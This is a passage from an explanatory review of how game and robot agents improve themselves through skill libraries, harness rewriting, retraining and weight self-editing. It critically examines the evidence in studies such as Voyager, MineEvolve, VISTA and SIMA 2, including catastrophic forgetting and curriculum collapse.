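The study's best-known claim, that Voyager reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, comes from the first row. But Voyager was still 13 times faster without its library, so nearly all of the advantage came from other parts of the system. The library seems to matter more later, since without it Voyager's discoveries tended to level off and it never made a diamond tool. With three runs, though, the difference for iron tools is well within the variation between runs, and the diamond result comes from a single success.

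A test in a new world gives more direct evidence that the library preserves abilities. Voyager started with an empty inventory and had up to 50 rounds for each of four new tasks. With its library, it completed all four in every run.

| Task in a new world | Rounds without library | Rounds with library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (two runs of three) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
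| Compass | 26 | 18 |

No tools or materials carried over, so the saved programs probably explain the faster results. They also helped AutoGPT, which succeeded in 4 of 12 runs with them and in none of 12 without them.

These counts exclude the practice rounds used to build the library. The library saved about 11 rounds per task on average, so if building it took the full 160 rounds of the exploration experiment, an agent would need to do about 15 such tasks to make up for them. Building the library therefore makes sense for an agent that will do hundreds of tasks, but not for one that will do only five.

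The quality of the library also depends heavily on the model that writes it. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did, but GPT-4 cost 15 times as much. Even GPT-4 called functions that didn't exist and tried to use cobblestone as fuel.

### Storing failures as well as successes

Neither JARVIS-1's memory nor Voyager's library contains advice on how to avoid past failures. An agent could also store useful lessons from failures, such as walking into the same bank of earth ten times.

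*MineEvolve* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that stores experience while its model stays fixed. After each step of a plan, the agent records whether the step succeeded, how the inventory changed, the type of any failure and whether it was making progress. A language model turns successful sequences into skills and repeated failures into "remedies", which describe when a problem occurs and how to fix it. For example, if the agent keeps moving near a tree without collecting any wood, the remedy is to clear the block in the way or try another route.

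The system creates a remedy only after the agent has failed several times recently or stopped making progress, so a single accidental failure isn't enough. It checks each new entry before storing it and rejects vague advice such as "try again", steps the agent can't carry out, and entries that conflict with those already accepted as reliable. When the agent gets stuck, the system keeps the completed part of the plan and uses the remedies to rewrite the rest.

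The team tested this on 70 tasks and reran JARVIS-1 and DEPS with the same newer language models and low-level controller. The table shows success rates with GPT-5.5, the best-performing planner.

| Tasks | DEPS | JARVIS-1 | MineEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| Iron | 20% | 38% | 60% |
| Diamond | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| All 70 tasks | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Two further experiments help explain the improvement. In the first, an agent that stored only remedies did better on the harder tasks than one that stored only skills, and an agent that stored both did best. In the second, the system completed 37% of the harder tasks when it created remedies from the full records, but 27% when it created them only from success or failure.

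The team also froze the store after different amounts of practice and tested the agent on hard tasks excluded from that practice. Success rose from 25% with an empty store to 30% after 50 episodes and 35% after 400. The first 50 episodes added about 4.5 points and the last 200 only 1.5, so new entries helped less as the store grew.

In a separate experiment on diamond tasks, knowledge from easier tasks helped more than practice on diamond tasks. An agent with only the easier knowledge succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.9% for one that had practised only on diamond tasks. A mixture of both reached 17.6%. *MineEvolve* gives these rates without margins of error, so it is uncertain whether the mixture is better than the easier knowledge alone. The advantage of easier tasks over diamond practice makes sense, because an agent that rarely reaches a diamond has few successes to learn from.

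### Where Minecraft agents now stand

Judging by these results, the best agents can make wooden and stone tools almost every time, succeed on more than half of iron tasks and still fail on most diamond tasks. Better language models have helped little. JARVIS-1's success rate on diamond tasks rose only from 8.4% to 10.3% when *MineEvolve* replaced Qwen3.5-Flash with GPT-5.5 as its planner.

A stricter test from a partly overlapping team had much less encouraging results. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let an agent practise in one world, then reset the world and inventory so that only its stored experience carried over. It compared experience from related tasks with no experience, experience from unrelated tasks, and experience from the related tasks in shuffled order. The table shows the average share of stages that the agent completed afterwards.

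| Test after the reset | None | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another type of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Making another wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Making another stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related experience didn't beat starting from nothing in any of the tests. With only five runs per condition, the results are too noisy to show that it did harm.

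One reason is that the agents rarely got far enough to use what they had stored. In a separate part of the study, 42 runs of each agent included collecting wood. The three best agents, which used a low-level controller without a language-model planner, went on to make planks in 20 to 23 of those runs, sticks in at most 14 and a crafting table in at most 2. JARVIS-1 with a GPT planner scored no better than an agent that did nothing.

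That result is hard to reconcile with the 94% that JARVIS-1 scored on wooden tasks in the other study. Part of the explanation is probably that MineEvolve's test included crafting as a ready-made action, while Song and colleagues used the game's ordinary movement, camera and inventory controls. Their tests of stored experience also allowed only 450 game steps per stage, or about 22 seconds at Minecraft's normal speed, whereas JARVIS-1's original tests allowed at least ten minutes per task. An agent with good plans could easily fail under these conditions. The study therefore shows that the gains reported elsewhere depend on an agent that can already perform the basic actions, but not that stored experience is useless.

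### Rewriting the code around the model

If an agent's weak point is carrying out its plans, changing the harness may help more than adding another plan. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated robots in *VISTA*. GPT-5.6 Sol makes the plans, and a vision-language-action model turns them into movements. The weights of both models stay fixed, while a coding agent based on GPT-6 rewrites the instructions, skills, stored knowledge and checks that connect the two models.

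People choose the tasks, but the coding agent chooses its own diagnostic trials. It starts from the best version of the harness so far, studies recordings of that version's failures and forms an explanation for them. It can then open a private session in the simulator, inspect the scene and move the robot to test that explanation. After revising the code, it submits a new version, which the system runs without the coding agent's help. The new version replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often. Rejected versions stay in an archive so the coding agent can return to their ideas.

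In one task, the robot had to put a carton on a rack, and it never succeeded with the initial harness. The first revision made the robot confirm that it had lifted the carton before moving it, and look for the carton again before retrying a failed grasp. Success rose to 56%. The remaining failures exposed a mistake in the new check, which measured the lift from the arm's position as it approached the carton rather than from where the gripper closed around it. After the coding agent corrected this and adjusted how the robot released the carton, all 16 attempts succeeded.

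On four tasks, two rounds of revision raised success by 86 points when the coding agent could run its own diagnostic trials, but by 56 points when it could only study recordings. The agent also used fewer tokens with the trials, about 92 million per task compared with 138 million without them.

| Benchmark | Initial harness | Selected harness |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 17.5% | 95.0% |
| RoboTwin | 48.5% | 74.0% |
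| RoboCasa365, "seen" tasks | 16.4% | 24.2% |
| RoboCasa365, "unseen" tasks | 4.7% | 13.3% |

These results need careful reading because the reported scores appear to come from the same scenes used to choose the final versions. For each LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa365 task, the system tried every submitted version twice in each of eight starting scenes and kept the best version. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues don't report a test on new scenes. Even the "unseen" RoboCasa365 tasks had their own rounds of revision, so they were not held out from VISTA.

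Picking the highest score favours lucky versions. If five versions of a harness all have a true success rate of 20% and each gets 16 independent attempts, the best score will average about 32%. The reported score can't fall, because the system keeps the old version unless a new one beats it. The RoboCasa365 gains of 7.8 and 8.6 points are small enough that much of them could be due to luck.

Luck can't explain the LIBERO-PRO result. A harness that worked half the time would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of succeeding in all 16 attempts, yet 34 of the 40 tasks with changed instructions had perfect scores. A more serious concern is that the coding agent may have tailored its code to the eight scenes. A rule for finding a carton could work in all of them and fail when the carton is somewhere else. Repeating the test in the same scenes, as the team did for at least one task, helps guard against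 luck but wouldn't reveal whether the code works in other scenes.

The selected harness also differs between tasks, so 95% is an average over many specialised versions, not the score of one general agent. Still, the carton example shows the coding agent fixing a real error in the robot's checks, and the original vision-language-action model scored only 11% on its own. VISTA very likely improved the robots a great deal on LIBERO-PRO, but how well the improvements carry over to new scenes is unknown. The team has not tried the method on physical robots.

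### When a library grows without helping

Storing a record takes almost no effort, but finding the right one gets harder as the collection grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, describes selection as harder than storage once a library is large. Retrieving the wrong record can be worse than retrieving none, because the model may follow a plan that doesn't fit the task.

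Prompt size is the easier problem to control. MineEvolve limits how much stored text it can add to the prompt. Between 50 and 400 episodes, its store grew from 75 entries to 334, but the text it retrieved only doubled, to about 1,200 tokens. Retrieval took a quarter of a second, and the number of model calls per task barely changed. VISTA uses far more tokens, 92 million per task, but it uses them while revising the harness, not every time the robot acts.

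Conflicts between new and stored entries are harder to handle. MineEvolve rejects new entries that contradict trusted ones, which protects good knowledge from a misleading failure but could also prevent an early mistake from being corrected. Rewriting old entries risks losing good knowledge instead. *SKILL-KD* (2026), which studied agents that answer questions about documents and edit spreadsheets, found that edits sometimes overwrote useful skills. One spreadsheet library also grew to 50 rules, some of which applied only to particular cells in a particular file.

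Much of the detailed evidence on growing libraries comes from office and coding tasks like these. In *Selm* (2026), a spreadsheet agent added five skills to its original five, and its accuracy stayed at 17.5%. In the next round, it added two more and marked down four poor ones, and accuracy rose to 30%. This suggests that marking down the poor skills helped, though the two new ones may also have contributed. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that stronger agents tended to finish with fewer skills, which they revised repeatedly, and that a wrong skill often caused errors in later tasks.

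In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the term "library drift" for cases where an agent's stored skills make it perform worse than it would with none. They suggest that the agent first saves skills without checking whether they help, near-duplicates and outdated skills then crowd out the useful ones, and the model finally follows bad advice with no error message to reveal the cause.

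To prevent this, they limited the library to 50 active skills, retired any that had poor results after at least 100 uses, and gave the model a guide to writing consistent skills. They tested the system with Claude Opus 4.7 on hard programming problems. Over 100 rounds, its success rate on problems not used for practice rose from about 26% to 58%.

The full system, in which a language model could reject all the retrieved skills as irrelevant, raised success by 33 points. A version that always used the closest match raised it by only 8. Voyager retrieves its five closest skills for every task, so letting it reject them all might help it too.

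The study offers less support for its central claim that unlimited growth does harm. The team didn't test a library without a size limit. Doubling the limit to 100 left the average gain almost unchanged, at 32 points, though results varied more between runs. The only version that ended up worse off kept too few skills. It retired them after just 20 uses, had only two active and lost about 2 points.

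The rule for retiring skills may also be at fault. It scores each skill as

$$\frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{uses}}$$

and the standard system retires a skill whose score is −0.1 or lower. On these problems, a skill that raised success from 26% to 40% would be very useful, but it would score 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the system would eventually retire it. The version that lost ground was stricter still, since it retired any skill that succeeded half the time or less. A better rule would compare success with and without the skill on the same kind of task. This requires some attempts without it, which are cheap for a programming agent but expensive for a robot.

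Managing the library also took time. A run with the full system lasted 6.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for one that never used its skills.

Whether a library helps may depend on how well the agent can check what it saves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites the benchmark SkillsBench, in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered performance by 1.3 points on average. *Library Drift* gives the effect as zero and cites a gain of 16.2 points for skills that people had curated. *SoK* contrasts the SkillsBench result with Voyager, which runs each program in the game before saving it. Han and colleagues warn that even when a larger library seems to help, the improvement may have come from a better planner.

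## Retraining the model on its own experience

Retraining can help where stored plans can't, as with JARVIS-1's unreliable controller, because it changes the weights that turn what the agent sees into movements. The loop has four steps:

1. The current version of the agent attempts tasks, and the system records each trajectory.
2. A judge scores the trajectories.
3. A training program adjusts the weights so that the agent becomes more likely to act as it did in the better attempts.
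4. The new version replaces the old one and makes the next set of attempts.

A retrained agent doesn't have to search a library before it acts, and it may improve even in situations unlike any stored entry. But the team can't delete a single bad lesson from the weights. If the judge accepted a hundred failed attempts as successes, the team has to return to an earlier copy of the weights or train again without those attempts.

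### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The training step can use imitation, which treats the agent's own successes as if they were human demonstrations. Let $R_i$ be the score of attempt i, and c the lowest score that counts as a success. Training looks for the weights θ that maximise

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\ge c}\;\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action a after observation o. Attempts that score below c drop out of the sum.

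Suppose an agent gathering berries walks straight to a bush in half of its attempts, which works 60% of the time, and searches along a river in the other half, which works 30% of the time. Two-thirds of its successes will come from walking straight to the bush. If the retrained agent uses the two methods in that proportion, its overall success rate rises from 45% to 50%, and two more rounds of retraining raise it to 54% and then 57%. In this simple model the rate can approach 60% but never pass it, because imitation only changes how often the agent uses each method.

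Reinforcement learning can also use the failures. In its basic form, it changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\Big],$$

where b is a baseline, such as the average score. The gradient, ∇, gives the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of an action. An attempt that scores above the baseline makes its actions more likely, and one that scores below makes them less likely. The table compares the two methods on four invented attempts with an average score of 55.

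| Score | Weight in imitation (threshold 50) | Weight in reinforcement learning (baseline 55) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | +25 |
| 60 | 1 | +5 |
| 55 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | −30 |

Imitation treats the attempt that scored 80 and the one that scored 55 as equally good examples. Reinforcement learning weights them differently, and the failed attempt changes the policy most. But a failed attempt may contain many sensible actions, and training the policy to avoid all of them can make it worse. Imitation is simpler and usually more stable. The two methods are equivalent when reinforcement learning uses a pass-or-fail score, no baseline and fresh attempts, because both then give each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0.

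Neither method gets far if the agent never succeeds. Imitation has no successful attempts to copy, and if every attempt scores zero, the baseline is also zero and reinforcement learning cannot favor one attempt over another. *ASH* (2026) describes an agent that learns from internet videos when it gets stuck, using its own experience to find relevant ones. In Pokémon Emerald, a role-playing game that takes dozens of hours, it kept making progress over several hours of play, while agents based on plain imitation or general-purpose models stalled within minutes. The agent needs no human-labeled data, but it does depend on other people having recorded useful videos.

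The SIMA Team write that SIMA 2's self-improvement loop trains the agent on its own scored experience, but they don't say whether they use imitation, reinforcement learning or both. The text of *SIMA 2* also doesn't state how much experience they used, how many rounds they ran, or whether each new version starts from the previous one or from the original agent. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the experiments exactly. They also can't tell how much the judge's finer distinctions matter, since scores of 51 and 95 might have had the same effect.

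### Where SIMA 2 started

The team describe SIMA 2's main training, which came before any self-directed practice, in much more detail. They started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini, and trained it to imitate recorded human play. They also trained it on a smaller set of examples to which Gemini Pro, a larger model, had added reasoning and dialogue, to teach the agent to connect its words with its actions.

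The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks that a program could check. Contractors explored a game from random starting points and suggested tasks that a player could do from there. The team found more tasks by running its checking programs over recordings of human play, then removed any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

This preparation was necessary. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's training environments and Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. At 3.2%, an agent would make about 31 attempts for each success. A judge that mistakes failures for successes does the most harm when successes are that rare.

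Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the agent as learning new games without additional human data. The claim is accurate only with the word "additional", because the agent began its practice with skills learned from many hours of human play in other games, several of which also involve gathering, crafting and building.

### Practice in ASKA

The SIMA Team ran three self-improvement experiments, which test different parts of the loop:

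| Experiment | Practice tasks | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks in ASKA | A fixed set | The same tasks | Gemini judge's score |
| Game progression in ASKA | Set by Gemini during play | Advancing through the technology tree on people's instructions | Progress in the game |
| Genie 3 worlds | Mainly navigation in urban scenes | Mainly navigation in natural scenes | Gemini judge's score |

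The task setter plays no part when the tasks are fixed, so any improvement has to come from scoring and retraining. The fixed tasks included gathering berries, walking to a rain collector, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. Over repeated rounds of practice, SIMA 2 went from passing fewer than a quarter of them to passing them all, and its average score rose above that of recorded play by people with several hours or more of experience in ASKA.

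This is good evidence that the agent learned something, since it came to recognise objects it had previously walked past, but weaker evidence that it plays as well as people do. Because the same judge trained and graded the agent, some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. For example, a person who glances around on the way to the berries would lose points for unnecessary actions. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, a task could also pass with one attempt scoring 90 and another scoring 20.

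The team's screen-reading programs were a more independent measure, and the team had already used them in ASKA to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how the agent did on these checks after practice.

Of the three experiments, only the game-progression one made full use of self-generated tasks, so the agent could add new skills as well as improve at a fixed list of tasks. The test covered the part of the technology tree that leads to a player's first villager. The agent built a shelter within an hour, which took it much further than either SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

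A shelter is better evidence than a score, because its existence in the game doesn't depend on a judge who may be lenient. Building it also requires many skills in the right order, so one badly learned step could have stopped the agent. But people supplied the order, so the test shows that the agent could carry out the steps and gives little evidence about whether it would have chosen them itself. The team reports how far the agent got, but not its success rate over repeated games.

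### Practice in generated worlds

An agent that practises for long enough in ASKA, a single game, may memorise its menus and landmarks. Genie 3 offers far more variety because it can create a new, photorealistic place from a text description or an image. It is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change when the agent acts.

The team used urban Genie 3 scenes for practice and natural ones for testing. In the urban scenes, SIMA 2 attempted tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. After retraining, its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The retrained agent also scored higher than the original on most tasks in the natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had never practised there.

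Since the test scenes differ from the practice scenes, the agent can't have succeeded by memorising where things were. This makes the experiment a better test of general learning than the fixed tasks in ASKA. However, improvement on most tasks can be weak evidence if there are few tasks. If practice had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least 12 of 20 tasks improved.

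A real improvement could also have more than one explanation. The agent may have become better at finding things, or it may have become used to Genie 3, whose worlds look and respond differently from the games in its earlier training. Either change would help in a forest generated by Genie 3, but only better searching would help in an ordinary game, so testing the agent in a game it had never played would distinguish between them.

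An agent's results in a generated world are also hard to check, because Genie 3 produces images and the judge has little evidence besides the video. That may be enough to tell whether the agent reached a mushroom, but less so to tell whether a container is full.

The SIMA Team call this a preliminary example of learning inside a general world model, and the description fits because the tasks are mainly navigation. An agent that can walk to a mushroom hasn't shown that it can pick, cook or trade it. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, have since announced a successor world model with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. More accurate physics could make more kinds of practice task worthwhile, since an agent can only learn to stack or pour in a world where objects behave properly.

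### Why retraining can erase old skills

Adding a program to Voyager's library does not change the other programs, but a neural network stores its abilities in shared weights. A weight change that helps an agent use ASKA's crafting menu may also affect how it uses another game's menu or answers mathematics questions. Training on the new task alone does not correct this, because the training data contains no examples that require the older abilities. Researchers call a severe loss of older abilities catastrophic forgetting.

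The SIMA Team measured it by giving SIMA 2 three written tests after each stage of its main training. The table shows how its scores changed relative to the Gemini model it started from.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These losses are shares of the original score, so a model that had solved 60% of the mathematics problems would solve about 45% after a loss of 25.5%. The team describe the losses as minor, and the losses are small compared with earlier cases the team cite, in which training only on actions left a model unable to hold a conversation. But losing a sixth to a quarter of its mathematics score is substantial for an agent whose main advantage over SIMA 1 is that it can reason. After reinforcement learning,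 the mathematics score partly recovered, while the code and science scores fell further. Without margins of error, it is unclear which of these later changes are real.

All of these figures are for the main training. The team don't report the same tests after practice in ASKA or Genie 3, so it's unclear whether, or how much, the self-improvement loop made the agent worse at games it already knew. Repeating the original evaluations after the last round of practice would have shown this.

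Google DeepMind regards this as an open research problem. In August 2026, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent and mentioned no successor. It announced research with the makers of EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one evolving universe for over 20 years. One aim is for agents to learn new skills there without losing old ones. The work starts in an offline copy of the game, and the announcement includes no results on forgetting.

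### Ways to limit forgetting

The most direct remedy is replay, which adds examples from earlier tasks to each new round of training. An agent practising in ASKA would also keep training on recordings from the games it learned before. If half of the examples are old, training takes about twice as many steps to cover the same amount of new experience. The choice of recordings also matters, because an agent's early successes may be slow and clumsy, and imitating them again can bring back old habits.

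Replaying gameplay wouldn't preserve the agent's mathematical ability, because the recordings contain no mathematics. To preserve it, a team can mix in general text and images like those the model originally learned from. The SIMA Team did this in SIMA 2's main training and found it crucial for preserving the model's language, vision and reasoning. They don't compare different proportions, so the table shows only the losses that remained with one particular mixture. This approach is easier for Google than for most researchers, who can download an open model but often not its training data.

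Another approach keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small module alongside them. A common version replaces a large array of weights W with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where A and B are narrow arrays that together contain far fewer numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, A and B together hold about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Removing the module restores the original model exactly. FIND's small corrective network is a related design.

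Even a small module can change the model's behaviour everywhere while it is switched on, so it doesn't prevent interference. A team could train a separate module for each game, but then the agent would need to know which one to use, and skills from one game would no longer help in another. A module's small size also limits how much it can learn.

Finally, a team can keep a copy of the earlier weights and go back to it if the new version is worse. Rollback can undo any kind of damage, but only if a test reveals it, and it also removes the new skill. It works best when the team makes small changes and tests the model after each one.

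### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, built such a test into the agent's routine. They also replaced gradient training with a method in which a language model analyzes its own failures and writes a short program that changes some of its weights directly.

The model is Qwen3.5-27B, which is openly available and has 27 billion weights. It acts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where it reads a description of a room and gives one command at a time, such as "go to fridge 1". It has 50 steps to finish each task, and the system cuts off any reply at 512 tokens. The practice tasks come from a fixed set and the simulator reports whether each one is complete, so the agent has no task setter and no model judges its work.

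Fan and colleagues divide the agent's time into days, when it works, and nights, when it examines a record of its work and may edit itself. On the night that produced a lasting change, the record covered 128 practice episodes with 4,418 steps, 1,366 of which contained no action. The model found that its reply in each of these steps had reached the token limit, which cut it off while it was still reasoning.

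One overlong reply tended to lead to another. The system passed the last 30 characters of the cut-off reply to the simulator as if they were a command, and this fragment then appeared in the agent's history. On the held-out tasks, the unedited agent wasted 27% of the steps that followed a step with an action, and 80% of the steps that followed six or more wasted steps in a row. Harder situations probably explain part of that difference.

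To find a cause inside the network, the model compared its internal activity during concise replies with its activity during replies that the system had cut off. The difference gave it a direction, u, which is a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The edit it kept was

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + 10\,uu^{\top}W,$$

where W is one of the network's 1,184 arrays of weights. The edit multiplies the part of that layer's output that lies along u by 11 and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

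The model reached this edit by trial and error. Changes to two later layers had no clear effect. A change to layer 16 seemed to make the replies longer, so the model reversed the change's sign and tried several strengths. It then requested a final check on 256 practice tasks that the system had withheld from it all night. The share of wasted steps was 6.3 percentage points lower with the edit, and the model kept it. The overnight run took 7.7 hours on one graphics processor.

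The team then ran the edited and unedited models 48 times on each of a set of held-out tasks:

| Measure | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% |
| Tasks completed in unfamiliar rooms | 37.8% | 42.2% |
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| Tokens per episode | 15,100 | 13,900 |

The gain of 3.6 percentage points in completed tasks (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.2) is very unlikely to be luck. When episodes were paired by task and random seed, 15.5% changed from failure to success and 11.9% changed from success to failure, and the gain is the difference between the two.

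The model mostly learned to stop deliberating sooner, rather than anything new about kitchens. Raising the token limit or keeping the cut-off fragments out of the agent's history might have recovered many of the same steps. The held-out test compares the edited model only with the unedited one, so it can't show whether editing the weights is better than these simpler fixes. The edit does reduce the compute needed for each episode, which a higher limit probably wouldn't.

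The model kept an edit on only the second of the four nights, though Fan and colleagues present the result as continual self-improvement over many rounds without collapse. The improvement lasted through the third and fourth nights because the weights didn't change again. Nobody yet knows whether a second successful edit would add to the first or undo it. The tests also cover only household tasks. Long deliberation can help with a hard mathematics problem, so an edit that discourages it could cause losses like those in SIMA 2's written tests.

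The experiment is more convincing as a demonstration of rollback. On the fourth night, a new edit appeared to increase the number of completed tasks in the model's own small tests. It produced no gain on the reserved tasks, so the model withdrew it. Without that final check, the model might have kept the edit.

However, the rule for keeping an edit can let through small declines in task completion. The failure that the model set out to fix must become clearly rarer, but the measured share of completed tasks only has to avoid falling by more than two standard errors. On the second night the standard error was 2.1 points, so an edit that truly lowered completion by 2 points would have only about a 15% chance of showing a fall large enough to fail this check. Several such edits could each pass and together make the agent noticeably worse. Testing every new version against the original model,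 as well as the previous night's, would help catch a slow decline.

People also guided the process, though the team describes it as free of human intervention. They wrote each night's instructions, which advised the model to look for an internal cause and to test edits at several strengths. After the first night produced no usable edit, they replaced the limit of 32 tasks per version in each comparison with a minimum of 64 for short comparisons. The successful edit came the next night. One night under the old rules is too little to show that the change led to the success, but larger tests make it easier to tell a real effect from noise.

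Smaller models from the same family kept no edits. The 2-billion-weight version completed too few tasks to begin, and the 4-billion and 9-billion versions had one night each. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears with scale. The 9-billion version's failure gives this some support, because it never tested its edit before the final check. But the 27-billion model also kept no edits on three of its four nights, so one unsuccessful night is weak evidence that a smaller model can't do it.

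## How self-chosen practice stalls or makes an agent worse

An agent can practise for weeks without improving, and some agents get worse. There is little direct evidence on why this happens to embodied agents. Much of what researchers know comes from language models that write their own mathematics or coding problems, which take far fewer resources to attempt than robot tasks. Jiang (2026) warns in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* that a method that works in one setting may not work in another. For example, a language model can answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as probably right, but there is no similar way to check whether two robot movements agree.

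### Repeating familiar tasks

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model tools for running code and for reading and writing files, and let it choose its own tasks. The agent worked on files, not in a physical or game world. It solved its chosen tasks very well but often chose badly. It sometimes set itself the same task in the next run because it had not recorded doing it, or had recorded the result but not the task. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

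Even an agent with good records can keep choosing familiar tasks. Without supervision, the agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognise perfect or square numbers. They note that such exercises are common in a model's training data. When a person asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off. The study gives no counts. Its model has only 4 billion weights, and a larger one might choose better.

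Any task setter trained on human text is likely to favour tasks that people have already described. In a kitchen, it may often propose wiping the table but never propose practising with a particular drawer that sticks, because nobody has written about that drawer. Suppose a task setter proposes writing a prime number checker 5% of the time and some unusual task once in 10,000 proposals. Over 100 independent proposals, it will suggest the prime checker five times on average and has about a 1% chance of suggesting the unusual task at all.

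Training the task setter on its own proposals can make them even less varied. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tracked the questions written by R-Zero, a system in which a language model trains on problems it generates. The questions became less diverse and longer. The added length can hide the loss of diversity, because a common measure of diversity counts different word pairs, and longer questions contain more of them. A version that also used a small amount of human data kept diversity and length stable.

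Another remedy is to penalise repetition. *Agent0* (2025) groups proposed tasks by how much their wording overlaps and penalises repeats within a batch. But two tasks can share few words and still require the same skill, and a penalty within one batch doesn't stop the setter from returning to the same task in the next. The system in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) instead groups mathematical problems by meaning, records which groups earlier rounds covered and encourages the model to write problems in the neglected ones. It did best on six of seven mathematics tests and beat R-Zero by about four points on two of them. The gain is modest, and mathematical problems are much easier to sort by meaning than robot tasks.

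A longer list of completed tasks is weak evidence of wider ability. Recognising prime, perfect and square numbers counts as three tasks, but the programs for all three need much the same few lines of arithmetic. An agent could complete a hundred such tasks and still be unable to do anything else.

### Tasks that are too easy or impossible

A task setter that can't measure the agent's ability may alternate between tasks too easy to teach the agent anything and tasks it can't do. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes this risk for open-ended problems, where no program can check the answers. A success rate near 100% or near zero on new tasks is a sign of the problem.

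A simple remedy is to try each task several times and drop it if the agent always succeeds or always fails. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses this filter with eight attempts per problem, for a language model that writes its own optimisation problems. But an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so the filter would discard many hard tasks that the agent could learn. It could also keep impossible tasks if a judge wrongly accepts some of the failed attempts. Eight attempts at every candidate task would take a robot a long time.

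Aiming for medium difficulty may not be enough either. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) changed the reward in Absolute Zero, a system that trains on its own coding problems, so that the task setter aimed for problems the model solved half the time. Accuracy on the validation problems fell slightly. The experiment covered only two small models, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on p(1 − p), which is highest when the success rate p is one half. One possible reason for the result is that two tasks with the same success rate can exercise different skills, as *CompassPlay* (2026) notes. CompassPlay rewards a task setter for problems that would change the model's weights in much the same direction as a reference set of problems would. People still decide what the practice is for, because someone has to supply the reference set.

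Learning progress avoids both extremes, as long as the agent can estimate it from few attempts. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) found that, of the methods they tested, only predicting progress from related goals let an agent fully master a large and changing set of goals. Mastery is better evidence than a well-chosen success rate because it shows that the agent learned the goals.

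An agent can stop improving even when its curriculum is well adjusted. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools, smaller models often leveled off within a few rounds, perhaps because the task writer and the solver had both reached the limit of what the model could do. More rounds are unlikely to help at that point.

### Narrowing to current weaknesses

It makes sense for an agent to practise what it does worst, as long as this doesn't crowd out its other tasks. Fang and colleagues guard against this in FIND by giving every task a minimum weight, but a decline in a mastered task could still take a while to show in its estimated success rate, which is based on 20 results. If the task received 4% of the practice, the robot would need about 500 attempts across all tasks to replace those results, more than it made in the typical six-hour run.

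An agent that improves itself towards a goal can also lose abilities that the goal leaves out. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter language model, which wasn't embodied, revise its own weights and harness for up to 30 hours. When its goal was to improve its knowledge, its score rose from 82% to 88% on short factual questions but fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on hard science questions. The system accepted any new version that ran properly, whether or not it was better.

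In each of the team's 12 runs without a named target benchmark, at least one of the four test scores fell. This is weak evidence that the practice did harm, because about 94% of runs would include a fall if each score moved up or down at random. The 12-point loss in science is stronger evidence, because the test has 198 questions and the model attempted each one three times.

### A robot that changed for 123 rounds without finishing its task

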